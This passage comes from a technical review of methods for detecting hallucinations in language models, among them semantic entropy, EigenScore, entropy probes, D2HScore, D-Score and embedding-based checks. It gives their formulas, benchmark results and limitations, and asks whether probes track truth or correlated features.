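The probe may have been a weak baseline because it used the last layer, and middle layers usually carry a clearer signal. It also performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, while semantic entropy needs no training.

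The entailment test can split answers that a person would treat as the same. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes only "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in different groups and wrongly reported a confabulation.

Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that resamples a sentence of a biography may write about the person's family in one run and their job in the next. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropies over the questions. The averages identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether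 each claim was likely to be true.

### Measuring scatter in hidden states

Sorting answers into groups treats any two answers as either the same or different, and it requires a model to compare the texts. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead compare the hidden states that the language model produced while writing the answers. This comparison can measure degrees of similarity.

Their method samples $K = 10$ answers and represents each by one vector, the hidden state of its last token in the middle layer. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$. If each has $d$ entries, the EigenScore is

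$$\Sigma = Z^\top J_d Z, \qquad E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K), \qquad \alpha = 0.001$$

The matrix $J_d$ centres each vector by subtracting the average of its own entries. $\Sigma$ then contains the dot product of every pair of centred answer vectors, and its determinant is the squared volume of the shape whose edges are these vectors. If all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, the shape is almost flat and its volume is close to zero. The regulariser $\alpha I_K$ adds a small number to the diagonal of $\Sigma$, so the logarithm is defined even when all ten answers are identical.

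Two answers are enough to see the effect. Suppose both vectors have length 1, and leave out the centring and the regulariser. If their cosine similarity is $c$, then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - c^2)$$

Two similar answers with $c = 0.95$ score ½ ln(1 − 0.9025) = −1.16. Two unrelated answers with $c = 0.10$ score ½ ln(1 − 0.01) = −0.005, so the scattered pair scores higher. The example fixes the vectors' length because longer vectors also raise the score.

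If the vectors follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance gives their entropy, apart from a scaling factor and a constant. EigenScore therefore roughly measures the entropy of points in space, while semantic entropy uses separate groups of answers.

Chen and colleagues sampled from the five most likely tokens at each step, with a top-p cut-off of 0.99 and a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens. Each cell in the table gives two AUROCs, with lexical similarity on the left and EigenScore on the right. Lexical similarity measures how many words the ten answers share in the same order.

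| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.748 → 0.804 | 0.749 → 0.815 | 0.738 → 0.765 | 0.826 → 0.827 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.748 → 0.795 | 0.774 → 0.838 | 0.749 → 0.782 | 0.829 → 0.830 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.712 → 0.765 | 0.728 → 0.817 | 0.715 → 0.779 | 0.782 → 0.803 |

Hidden states helped most on CoQA and SQuAD, where the answers are longer. TriviaQA answers are usually one or two words long. On that dataset, perplexity, a score based on the token probabilities of a single answer, beat EigenScore on all three models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85, so generating ten answers brought no benefit.

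Chen and colleagues also report that EigenScore beat semantic entropy on CoQA, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.73 compared with 0.63 to 0.65. They copied the semantic entropy figures from another paper instead of running the method themselves, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

On CoQA, hidden states from layers near the middle worked much better than those from the first or last layers, and the last token's state worked better than an average over all tokens. Sampling more answers helped, up to about 15. A temperature above 1 made detection considerably worse, probably because it makes even well-known answers vary. Generating the answers takes most of the time, since the clipping and the score together take about 0.06 seconds per question. SelfCheckGPT, which uses another model to compare the texts, took about ten times as long overall.

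On ready-made answers, which sampling methods ignore, EigenScore stayed near chance in Aiersilan's tests.

### Clipping extreme values

If a model gives the same false answer every time, the vectors coincide and EigenScore is low. Chen and colleagues tried to make such answers vary. They noticed that the second-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B contains many extreme values and suspected that these values make the model overconfident.

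Their remedy, feature clipping, keeps the vectors of 3,000 recent tokens in memory. For each entry of the hidden state, it finds the range that excludes the highest and lowest 0.2% of the stored values. It then moves any new value outside that range to the nearest limit, so if the range runs from −3 to 3, a value of 40 becomes 3. The clipping happens while the model writes, so it changes the next-token probabilities and can change the answers.

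Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 points on CoQA and Natural Questions with LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B. Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with three questions that LLaMA-7B answered identically in every sample. Their example scores use base-10 logarithms, and they count an answer as a hallucination if its score is above −1.74.

| Question | Repeated answer | Reference answer | EigenScore |
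|---|---|---|---|
| Top five wine-producing states | California | Washington | −2.42 → −1.32 |
| Who you are in *Assassin's Creed 4* | Edward Kenway | Third-person perspective | −2.67 → −1.68 |
| Singer on "The Great Gig in the Sky" | Freddie Mercury | Clare Torry | −2.63 → −2.38 |

Clipping pushed the first two answers over the threshold, but both are defensible. California produces more wine than any other US state, and Edward Kenway is the game's main character. They counted as errors only because the dataset's reference answers are poor. The third answer is plainly false, and it stayed below the threshold even though Torry now appeared in one of the ten samples. These examples show that clipping can make a model less consistent, but they are little evidence that it does so mainly when the model is wrong.

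### Predicting the scatter without sampling

Generating ten answers per question takes too much compute for many uses. Kossen and colleagues asked whether a single hidden state indicates how much the answers would vary. Their semantic entropy probe is a logistic regression, like the probes that predict correctness, but it is trained to predict semantic entropy instead.

To create the training data, the researchers have the model answer each question once with greedy decoding and store a hidden state from that answer. They then sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute the semantic entropy from those ten. They divide the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups at the threshold that makes the entropy values within each group as similar as possible. The probe learns to predict a question's group from the stored hidden state. This training doesn't require the correct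 answers, so the researchers can use any suitable set of questions.

At test time, the probe needs only one answer. It can also use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, with slightly lower accuracy. The main tests used short answers from Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini to questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open. The probes predicted high entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. These figures measure how well a probe detects uncertainty, not how well it detects false answers.

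An experiment with Llama-2-7B suggests that the probe responds to uncertainty itself. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to TriviaQA questions, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had not been trained on such passages. Its high score on BioASQ with Llama-2-7B, however, could have come just from recognising yes-or-no questions, which are common in that dataset and leave little room for different answers.

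Kossen and colleagues compared entropy probes with probes trained on correctness at detecting false answers. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average difference was small, ranging from 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probes to 2.8 points in favour of the entropy probes. On unseen datasets, the entropy probes led by 7.7 points on Llama-2-7B, 9.9 on Phi-3 Mini and 10.5 on Mistral-7B. On 70-billion-parameter models, which also wrote full-sentence answers, they led by 2.2 to 7.9 points. The entropy probes still did worse than methods that generate ten extra answers.

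A probe trained on correctness may learn which subjects a model tends to get wrong in one dataset, and that knowledge is of little use in another. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to predict because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on facts outside it. In their tests, probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness.

### Spread over the tokens of one text

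Semantic entropy and EigenScore measure spread across answers, but a detector can also measure the spread of the tokens' hidden states within one answer. If a model writes the same 20-word sentence ten times, the spread across answers is zero, but the spread across tokens can be large because the words in the sentence differ. If the model instead gives ten different one-token answers, the spread across answers is large, but there is no spread within each answer.

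D2HScore, which Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *D2HScore*, assumes that a false answer has too little spread. It combines two measurements from a single generation and needs no training. The first, dispersion, is the average distance of the tokens' hidden states from their centre. For an answer with $T$ tokens, the dispersion at layer $\ell$ is

$$D_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t^{(\ell)} - c_\ell \rVert, \qquad c_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}$$

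The method averages this value over all layers. The second measurement, drift, uses the tokens that the answer's last token attends to most. The method averages their hidden states at each layer and measures how far this average moves from one layer to the next. D2HScore scales both measurements to a comparable range and adds them with equal weight. It treats a low total as a sign of hallucination.

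D2HScore, by Ding and colleagues, is based on the idea that a sound answer contains varied information and that the model keeps refining its main ideas from layer to layer. HalluShift is based on the opposite expectation, that false answers disturb the flow between layers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured cosine distance on HaluBench and found that false answers changed less, which supports D2HScore.

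The table compares D2HScore with the model's confidence, taken from its highest token probabilities. TheoremQA contains science problems that require a theorem, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and Belebele tests reading comprehension. Each cell gives the AUROC of confidence on the left and of D2HScore on the right.

| Model | GSM8K | TheoremQA | MMLU | Belebele |
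|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.63 | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.44 → 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.53 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.81 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.54 → 0.67 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.76 | – | – |

D2HScore beat confidence in every case, but the spread of hidden states contributed little to its two highest scores, because confidence alone already reached 0.88 and 0.92 in those cases. On MMLU, other training-free scores slightly beat D2HScore for both ordinary Llama models. On maths problems in French and Japanese, D2HScore scored between 0.61 and 0.71 for the two models tested. Any answer that did not match the reference counted as a hallucination, so the maths results mostly concern wrong solutions rather than invented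 facts.

### When more spread is the warning sign

In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption about tokens. They expect an unsupported claim to leave traces of conflicting information in the hidden states, making those states spread out in more directions.

D-Score places the hidden states of a text's tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix and computes its singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ These show how strongly the hidden states extend along a series of perpendicular directions. The score counts the directions that are not much weaker than the strongest one:

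$$D_\tau = \#\{\, i : \sigma_1/\sigma_i \le \tau \,\}$$

If the singular values are 10, 6, 4 and 1 and $\tau = 3$, the ratios of the largest value to each value are 1, 1.7, 2.5 and 10. Three of these are below $\tau$, so the D-Score is 3. The method classifies an answer as a hallucination if its score is above a chosen threshold. It requires one pass over an existing text and no additional generations.

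The closest earlier method is LLM-Check, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in 2024. Like D-Score, it examines a single response, and it can use hidden states, attention maps or output probabilities. Its hidden-state score summarises the overall size of the singular values, whereas D-Score counts how many are close to the largest. Raimondi and colleagues compared the two on FAVA-Annotation, a collection of model outputs with labelled factual errors, and on the summaries in RAGTruth. In each cell, LLM-Check's AUROC is on the left and D-Score's is on the right.

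| Model | FAVA-Annotation | RAGTruth summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.62 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

D-Score did best in all six comparisons, but these are weak detectors. D-Score caught only 12% to 18% of the hallucinated texts at a false positive rate of about 5%. The AUROCs also come from the layer that worked best for each model, so results might be worse if the layer had to be chosen in advance.

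Text length could account for part of the signal. A text with $T$ tokens can have at most $T$ singular directions, so a longer text can reach a higher score. A longer text also has more chances to contain an error, and a single error was enough to label the whole text as hallucinated. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave tests on texts of similar length to future work.

They also tested whether D-Score works better on errors the model can recognise. They asked each model whether each FAVA text contained a hallucination, then removed the hallucinated texts it had failed to flag. On Llama-3-8B, this left 118 texts and raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.73. AUROC rose by less than two points on Vicuna-7B and did not change on Llama-2-7B, so the support for their explanation comes mainly from one model.

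D2HScore and D-Score do not strictly contradict each other, because one measures distance and the other counts directions. Take two texts with two tokens each:

| Tokens' hidden states | Dispersion | Singular values | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (−10, 0) | 10 | 14.1 and 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

The tokens in the top row lie far apart along one line. Those in the bottom row lie close together but point in two directions. Both methods would treat the bottom pattern as more suspicious. Real hallucinations might look like this, but the two methods have been tested on different material. D2HScore's tests used answers that the models wrote themselves, mostly to reasoning and multiple-choice questions, while D-Score's used existing texts with labelled errors. A developer can't assume that either more or less spread across tokens means a higher risk.

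### False answers that never vary

Sampling cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time. In two of Chen and colleagues' examples, LLaMA-7B gave the same answer in all ten samples. It correctly called the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor "electors", but it wrongly named the Detroit Red Wings, instead of the Montreal Canadiens, as the team with the most Stanley Cups. Both answers had an EigenScore of −2.63 and would have a semantic entropy of 0, so no threshold on either score can flag the wrong answer without also flagging the correct one.

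Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent errors from their definition of confabulation. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar says in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024). Generating more answers doesn't help if they all repeat the mistake, and a semantic entropy probe has the same limit because it learns to predict the entropy of sampled answers. The same problem arises in code when a model makes the same mistake in every program sampled for a task.

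How much this matters depends on the share of errors that are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat a probe that could in principle learn to recognise other kinds of error, and they conclude that confabulations made up a large part of the mistakes in their tests. TruthfulQA is less favourable, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's sampling detector scored below chance on it. Chen and colleagues report better results on the same benchmark, where EigenScore classified 77% of answers correctly with five example questions in the prompt and 81% with fifty. They do not give the share of false answers, which makes these accuracies hard to compare with an AUROC.

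Methods that measure spread across tokens do not depend on variation between samples, so they could in principle detect an error that the model repeats across samples. But D-Score's designers expect it to work only if the false claim conflicts with something else the model represents. There may be no such conflict if the model learned from its training data the false claim that the Red Wings won the most Stanley Cups.

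## Can distances between sentence embeddings detect factual errors?

EigenScore compares answers using the hidden states of the model that wrote them, so it works only on open models. A sentence encoder can process the output of any system, because it is a separate model that turns a finished text into a single vector, called a sentence embedding. But it has no access to the generating model's hidden states, so it misses any signs of uncertainty there.

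Alansari and Luqman say embedding-based detection captures differences in meaning robustly, but is weaker on unfamiliar subjects and in languages with little training data. Other experiments are less favourable, finding that encoders can often detect an answer that has drifted off topic but tend to miss a single wrong name, number or date.

### Distances between answers

Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, tested whether false answers are spread differently in embedding space from correct ones. They used 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. Llama 2's training data end when this period begins and Llama 3's cover all of it, so they counted every answer from Llama 2 as hallucinated and every answer from Llama 3 as correct.

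They extracted between one and ten keywords from each answer and used BERT to turn the keywords into a vector of 768 numbers. They then measured the Minkowski distance between pairs of vectors:

$$d(x, y) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. A lower $p$ gives more weight to differences spread over many entries. For example, the points (5, 0) and (3, 4) are both 5 away from the origin when $p = 2$. When $p = 0.5$, (5, 0) is still 5 away, but (3, 4) is 13.9 away.

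To classify a new answer, the detector measures its distance to every hallucinated and every correct training answer. It then compares each set of distances with the distances between training answers within that group, and assigns the new answer to the group with the better match.

The distances within the two groups differed significantly for every $p$ and every number of keywords, but the detector's best accuracy was only 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 66% with a single keyword and $p = 0.5$, while other settings in the main results ranged from 47% to 63%. Ricco and colleagues tried 210 combinations and picked the best by its accuracy on the test answers, so 66% is probably an overestimate. They rank their method second among eleven detectors, but they copied the other scores from a paper that used TruthfulQA.

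### Why a significant difference can be a weak signal

A significance test checks whether two averages or distributions differ at all, but a detector has to classify individual answers, which is much harder if the distributions overlap.

Suppose the distances in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. With half a million distances in each group, the gap would be about 250 times its standard error, so chance could not explain it. But the best threshold would classify only 60% of individual distances correctly, and AUROC would be 0.64. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is 0 when they match, would be 0.125. Ricco and colleagues report divergences between 0.05 and 0.14 in their main results.

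Their half a million distances are also not independent, because they came from 1,024 answers per group and each answer appears in 1,023 pairs. The result is therefore less certain than the test indicates.

A more basic problem is that the hallucinated answers came from Llama 2 and the correct ones from Llama 3, so the detector may simply have learned to tell the two models' writing apart. Ricco and colleagues acknowledge that some of Llama 3's answers may also have been false.

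Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), most of the same group, removed this problem in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*. They asked ten models 200 questions each, 150 times per question, and kept the questions that a model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes falsely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. Correct answers usually lay closer together than false ones, but a correct and a false answer were on average only 1.13 times as far apart as two answers of the same kind.

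They then used the labels to find the single direction that best separates correct from false answers, which raised the ratio to 7.26. Part of that increase may be overfitting, because each question had at most 150 answers in a space of 384 dimensions. Accuracy on held-out answers is more informative, and it averaged 87%. But the method needs about 30 to 50 labelled answers to the same question from the same model, so it is useful for labelling a large research dataset but not for checking a chatbot's answer to a new question.

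*A novel hallucination classification framework (2025)* reports a more promising result, that hallucinated answers form a distinct cluster. Its evidence is that they lie further from the expected answers than correct ones do. A deployed system does not have the expected answers, so it cannot measure this distance.

### Comparing an answer with its source

In retrieval-augmented generation, a detector can compare the answer with the documents that the model received. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested this approach with a risk score for each response $r$ and its set of documents $D$:

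$$S(r) = 1 - \max_{d \in D} \cos\big(\phi(r), \phi(d)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the sentence encoder. A response that closely resembles one of the documents gets a score near zero. The main experiments averaged this score with two others, one based on a model that judges whether the documents entail the response and one based on the similarity of individual words.

Sinha set the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses known examples to guarantee an error rate. The method sorts the scores of $n$ hallucinated examples from lowest to highest and picks the one at position $\lceil (n+1)\alpha \rceil$. With 600 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 31st-lowest score. New hallucinations from the same source will exceed it about 95% of the time. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, which Sinha measured separately:

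| Dataset | Origin of the false text | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT's false answers | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Responses from six models | 88% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |

Flagging 95% of texts at random would catch 95% of hallucinations, with a false positive rate of 95%. At this threshold, the scores were useless on HaluEval, barely better than chance on RAGTruth, and somewhat informative on WikiBio.

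A larger encoder from OpenAI also had a false positive rate of 100% on HaluEval. When GPT-4o-mini was given the document and the response and asked whether the response was faithful, it wrongly flagged only 7% of correct answers. But it caught just 67% of the hallucinations, so comparing it with detectors set to catch 95% is unfair. Sinha estimated that at a catch rate of 67%, embeddings would still flag about 78% of correct answers, which is worse than the 67% expected from flagging answers at random.

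### The treaty of 1648

Suppose a document contains the sentence "The treaty was signed in 1648" and a model outputs "The treaty was signed in 1658". The output is wrong, but it differs from the source by one digit, and the two sentences have nearly the same embedding.

The cause is encoder training, which moves the vectors of related texts together and those of unrelated texts apart. Marín (2026) argues in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that this rewards similarity of topic, vocabulary and sentence structure, whether or not the statements are true. Encoders are particularly weak with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used encoders on financial text and found that they generally struggled with numerical details, such as the difference between growth of 2% and 20%.

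Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, changed only the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers. The embeddings of the original and altered answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, compared false copies of a text with faithful rewrites of it. The false copies had an average similarity of 0.99 to the original, while the rewrites had 0.83. In 99.6% of cases, the false copy was closer to the original than the rewrite was. This was a severe test because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals.

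If those averages applied to the treaty, "signed in 1658" would have a risk score of 0.01. A correct paraphrase, such as "Both sides put their names to the peace in 1648", would score 0.17. Any threshold low enough to flag the false answer would flag the correct one too. Swapped answers are much easier to detect, because an answer about football has little in common with a document about a treaty.

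### How far to trust the Semantic Illusion

Sinha's study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and some of its samples are small. The RAGTruth result is based on 65 correct responses, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 77% to 95%. Only 8% of the 238 WikiBio texts were free of hallucinations, so the 50% figure comes from at most about 19 texts. The judge's false positive rate is 7% in the main results but 11% in an appendix.

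The study also calls HaluEval's errors real hallucinations, although the benchmark's creators asked ChatGPT to write them. RAGTruth is better evidence about ordinary errors because its responses come from models doing normal tasks.

One of the study's conclusions conflicts with its own data. Hallucinations had the higher average score on both WikiBio (0.162 compared with 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 compared with 0.302), with a wider gap on WikiBio. Yet Sinha states that the scores run in opposite directions on the two datasets, and uses this to argue that better-trained models make errors that embeddings cannot detect. The datasets also differ in task and labelling, so comparing them cannot show that better training caused the difference in results.

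Marín obtained a very different result on HaluEval's questions, where the cosine similarity between question and answer reached an AUROC of 0.941. This is evidence against the claim that embeddings contain no usable signal on this benchmark. It does not refute Sinha's measurement, which compared answers with documents and used one strict threshold, whereas AUROC covers all thresholds.

That signal may have little to do with truth. Marín suggests that false answers written on request carry traces of the instruction. To get more natural errors, Marín used a non-expert's answers to 212 questions, written from memory and matched in length to correct answers. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the encoder, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. However, when Claude wrote false answers to the same questions on request, the correct answer was closer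 in 73% to 76% of pairs, so writing on request can't fully explain why HaluEval is easier.

The kind of error mattered more than who wrote it. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the non-expert described the repair of misfolded proteins, using vocabulary from another part of biology. On questions about such mechanisms and other general knowledge, the correct answer was closer 88% of the time. The figure was only 57% in subjects with fixed formats, where, for example, a wrong explanation of a database command kept the usual form and vocabulary of a correct one. On TruthfulQA, where false answers repeat common misconceptions, AUROC was 0.365, so the false answers tended to be closer to the question than the true ones.

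### Training an encoder on contradictions

If ordinary training makes encoders insensitive to facts, different training might help. *SparseCL (2024)* trains an encoder to find sentences that contradict each other. It assumes that a contradiction changes only a few aspects of the meaning, so the difference between the two vectors should be concentrated in a few entries. Cosine similarity doesn't measure this concentration. For example, the differences (0.4, 0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) both have length 0.4, so they give the same cosine similarity when the vectors being compared have length 1. SparseCL adds a measure of concentration called Hoyer sparsity, which is 1 for the first difference and 0 for the second.

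Adeola trained a small encoder on 66,610 sets of texts, each containing an original, a faithful rewrite and an altered copy. After training, the rewrite was closer to the original than the altered copy was in 29% of test cases, up from 0.4%. This is a large change, but the altered copy was still closer in 71% of cases. The encoder also learned to give lower similarity scores to texts that leave out information, which makes it unsuitable for checking summaries. The correlation between its scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

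Hoche and colleagues had more success by giving the encoder the question along with each answer. Their training data came from Llama-3.1-8B, which answered the same questions several times, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. For a correct answer $a$, another correct answer $a^+$ and a wrong answer $a^-$ to the same question, the loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \cos(a, a^-) - \cos(a, a^+) + 0.2\big)$$

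If the two correct answers have a similarity of 0.8 and the wrong answer has a similarity of 0.7 to a correct one, the loss is 0.1. The loss reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.2, so the encoder has to give weight to the words that decide the answer.

They used the encoder to measure disagreement among 20 sampled answers and tested it on 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of which involved questions about images. Replacing a general encoder with theirs raised the average AUROC from 0.679 to 0.759. Removing the question from the encoder's input lowered the average to 0.742. Like other sampling methods, this method misses errors that the model repeats in every answer.

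The choice of encoder may matter even without special training. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain (2026)* compared true statements with copies that named the wrong entity, using a score that combines relevance to the question with new information. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the true statement almost always scored higher in many settings. A much smaller encoder did worse. Qwen3-Embedding-4B builds on a language model, so it may have learned which names and descriptions go together, such as Canberra and the capital of Australia. But the statements followed fixed templates, and ranking a true statement above its false copy is easier than detecting an error in a single statement.

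## Do these detectors measure truth or something that accompanies it?

A probe learns whatever separates correct answers from false ones in its training data. That could be truth, or it could be something that often accompanies false answers, such as low model confidence, an obscure subject, or unusual length. A detector that relies on one of these features can score well on a benchmark and still miss the errors that lack it.

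AUROC alone cannot tell these explanations apart. Researchers need tests in which truth and the rival feature lead to different predictions:

| What the detector may read | Test | What a detector of truth would do |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Change the question so that the same answer becomes false | Reverse its verdict |
| The model's confidence | Use questions on which the model is confidently wrong | Flag the answers anyway |
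| Recall of a familiar subject | Use false answers about well-known subjects | Flag them |
| Difficulty of the question | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | Give the wrong answer a higher risk score |
| Length or style | Match answers in length and reword them | Keep the same verdict |

### Hard questions and unfamiliar subjects

*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) sampled several answers to each question and labelled the question "Known" if all the answers were right and "Unknown" if all were wrong. Linear probes predicted these labels accurately from hidden states. The labels describe questions rather than answers, so a probe trained on correctness could learn the same distinction and ignore what the model answered.

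Such a probe could still score well. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions and 20 of 100 hard ones correctly. A detector that scores every hard question 1 and every easy question 0 has an AUROC of 0.85, counting ties as half.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tests whether familiarity with the subject explains the signal. The researchers had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each false answer, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change exceeded the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject. They called the other errors "unassociated".

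The paper's example of an associated error is the answer that Obama was born in Chicago. He lived and worked there, so the two names often appear together in training data. A made-up birthplace for someone the model has no information about would be an unassociated error.

They then trained detectors on each kind of error separately, with equal numbers of correct and false answers:

| What the detector reads | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
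|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.63 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.48 / 0.52 |

*AUROC for Llama-3-8B on the left of each slash and Mistral-7B on the right.*

Page views contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they detected unassociated errors almost as well as hidden states did. This supports the paper's argument that hidden states mainly reflect recall, which would also explain the poor results on associated errors.

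Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's false answers, but they were more common on popular subjects. They rose from 1% of all answers about the least viewed subjects to 14% about the most viewed, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. If people mostly ask chatbots about well-known subjects, a probe will miss more errors in practice than the overall figures suggest.

Some of the overlap is unavoidable because the researchers selected associated errors that depend on the subject in the way correct answers do. They acknowledge this for attention, and checked it by corrupting the hidden states of the subject and of the last token instead. Corrupting either one affected associated errors about as much as correct answers. The probes still scored 0.63 and 0.69, which is above chance, so recall doesn't account for the whole signal. The experiment covered only short factual completions.

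### Two ways of reaching a verdict

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* examines where a probe's information comes from. The researchers trained probes on 12 models, then blocked all later tokens from attending to the key words in each question ("capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?"). The paper calls an answer "question-anchored" if the block changed the probe's prediction and "answer-anchored" if it didn't.

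Sorting answers by whether the verdict changed guarantees a difference between the groups, so the evidence for two mechanisms comes from further tests. In one, the researchers replaced the subject of each question the model had answered correctly with a subject from another question. The probe reversed its verdict much more often for question-anchored answers. In another, they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone. Verdicts on question-anchored answers shifted substantially, but those on answer-anchored ones hardly changed.

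To judge whether a short answer is true, a detector has to take the question into account. "Columbia" is the correct answer to a question about South Carolina's capital but not to one about North Carolina's. If a probe gives "Columbia" the same score in both cases, it isn't measuring whether the answer is correct. It may instead have learned how a model tends to write when it is guessing. A longer answer, such as "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia", can be checked without the question because it states the whole claim.

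Question-anchored verdicts are better candidates for a measure of truth, but they also fit the recall explanation. Answers with question-anchored verdicts were more often correct and concerned more popular subjects than answers with answer-anchored verdicts. The association between Obama and Chicago also depends on the question, so a question-anchored probe could give the same verdict for that association as for knowledge.

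Distinguishing the two mechanisms is useful in practice even if neither measures truth. A classifier could identify from hidden states which mechanism applied to an answer. Two detection methods that use this information, one of which combines specialised probes, improved AUROC by up to 10%.

### A large advantage and a small one

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier trained on hidden states did much better than methods that use only the model's output. In the paired set-up on TruthfulQA, a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Three output-only methods, P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy, scored between 0.44 and 0.64 on the four models where they were tested.

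Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked how much hidden states add to everything a detector could learn from the output and the prompt. They combined five kinds of information:

- which answer the model gave
- surface features such as length
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples
- the text of the prompt

They trained a classifier on each kind and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a probe on hidden states, and measured the improvement.

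Both tasks concern cybersecurity. In the open-ended task, a model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and gives the matching identifier from a public catalogue. The other task consists of multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Output and prompt | Hidden states alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
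| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

*AUROC; the multiple-choice baseline includes both the selected option and the model's full response.*

Hidden states added 0.004 to the combined detector's AUROC on Llama's identifiers and 0.039 on its multiple-choice answers. On Qwen's identifiers, they initially added less than 0.002. Li and colleagues then turned each identifier into a separate statement that it exists and probed the hidden states for that statement. This raised the probe's own AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but raised its contribution to the combined detector only to 0.004.

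The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement. Cho and colleagues compared a classifier trained on labelled answers with individual scores that were not trained on labels. Li and colleagues trained both the detector and the baseline on labels. They also found that removing token probabilities and repeated samples from the baseline made the hidden states look more valuable, even though the combined detector became worse.

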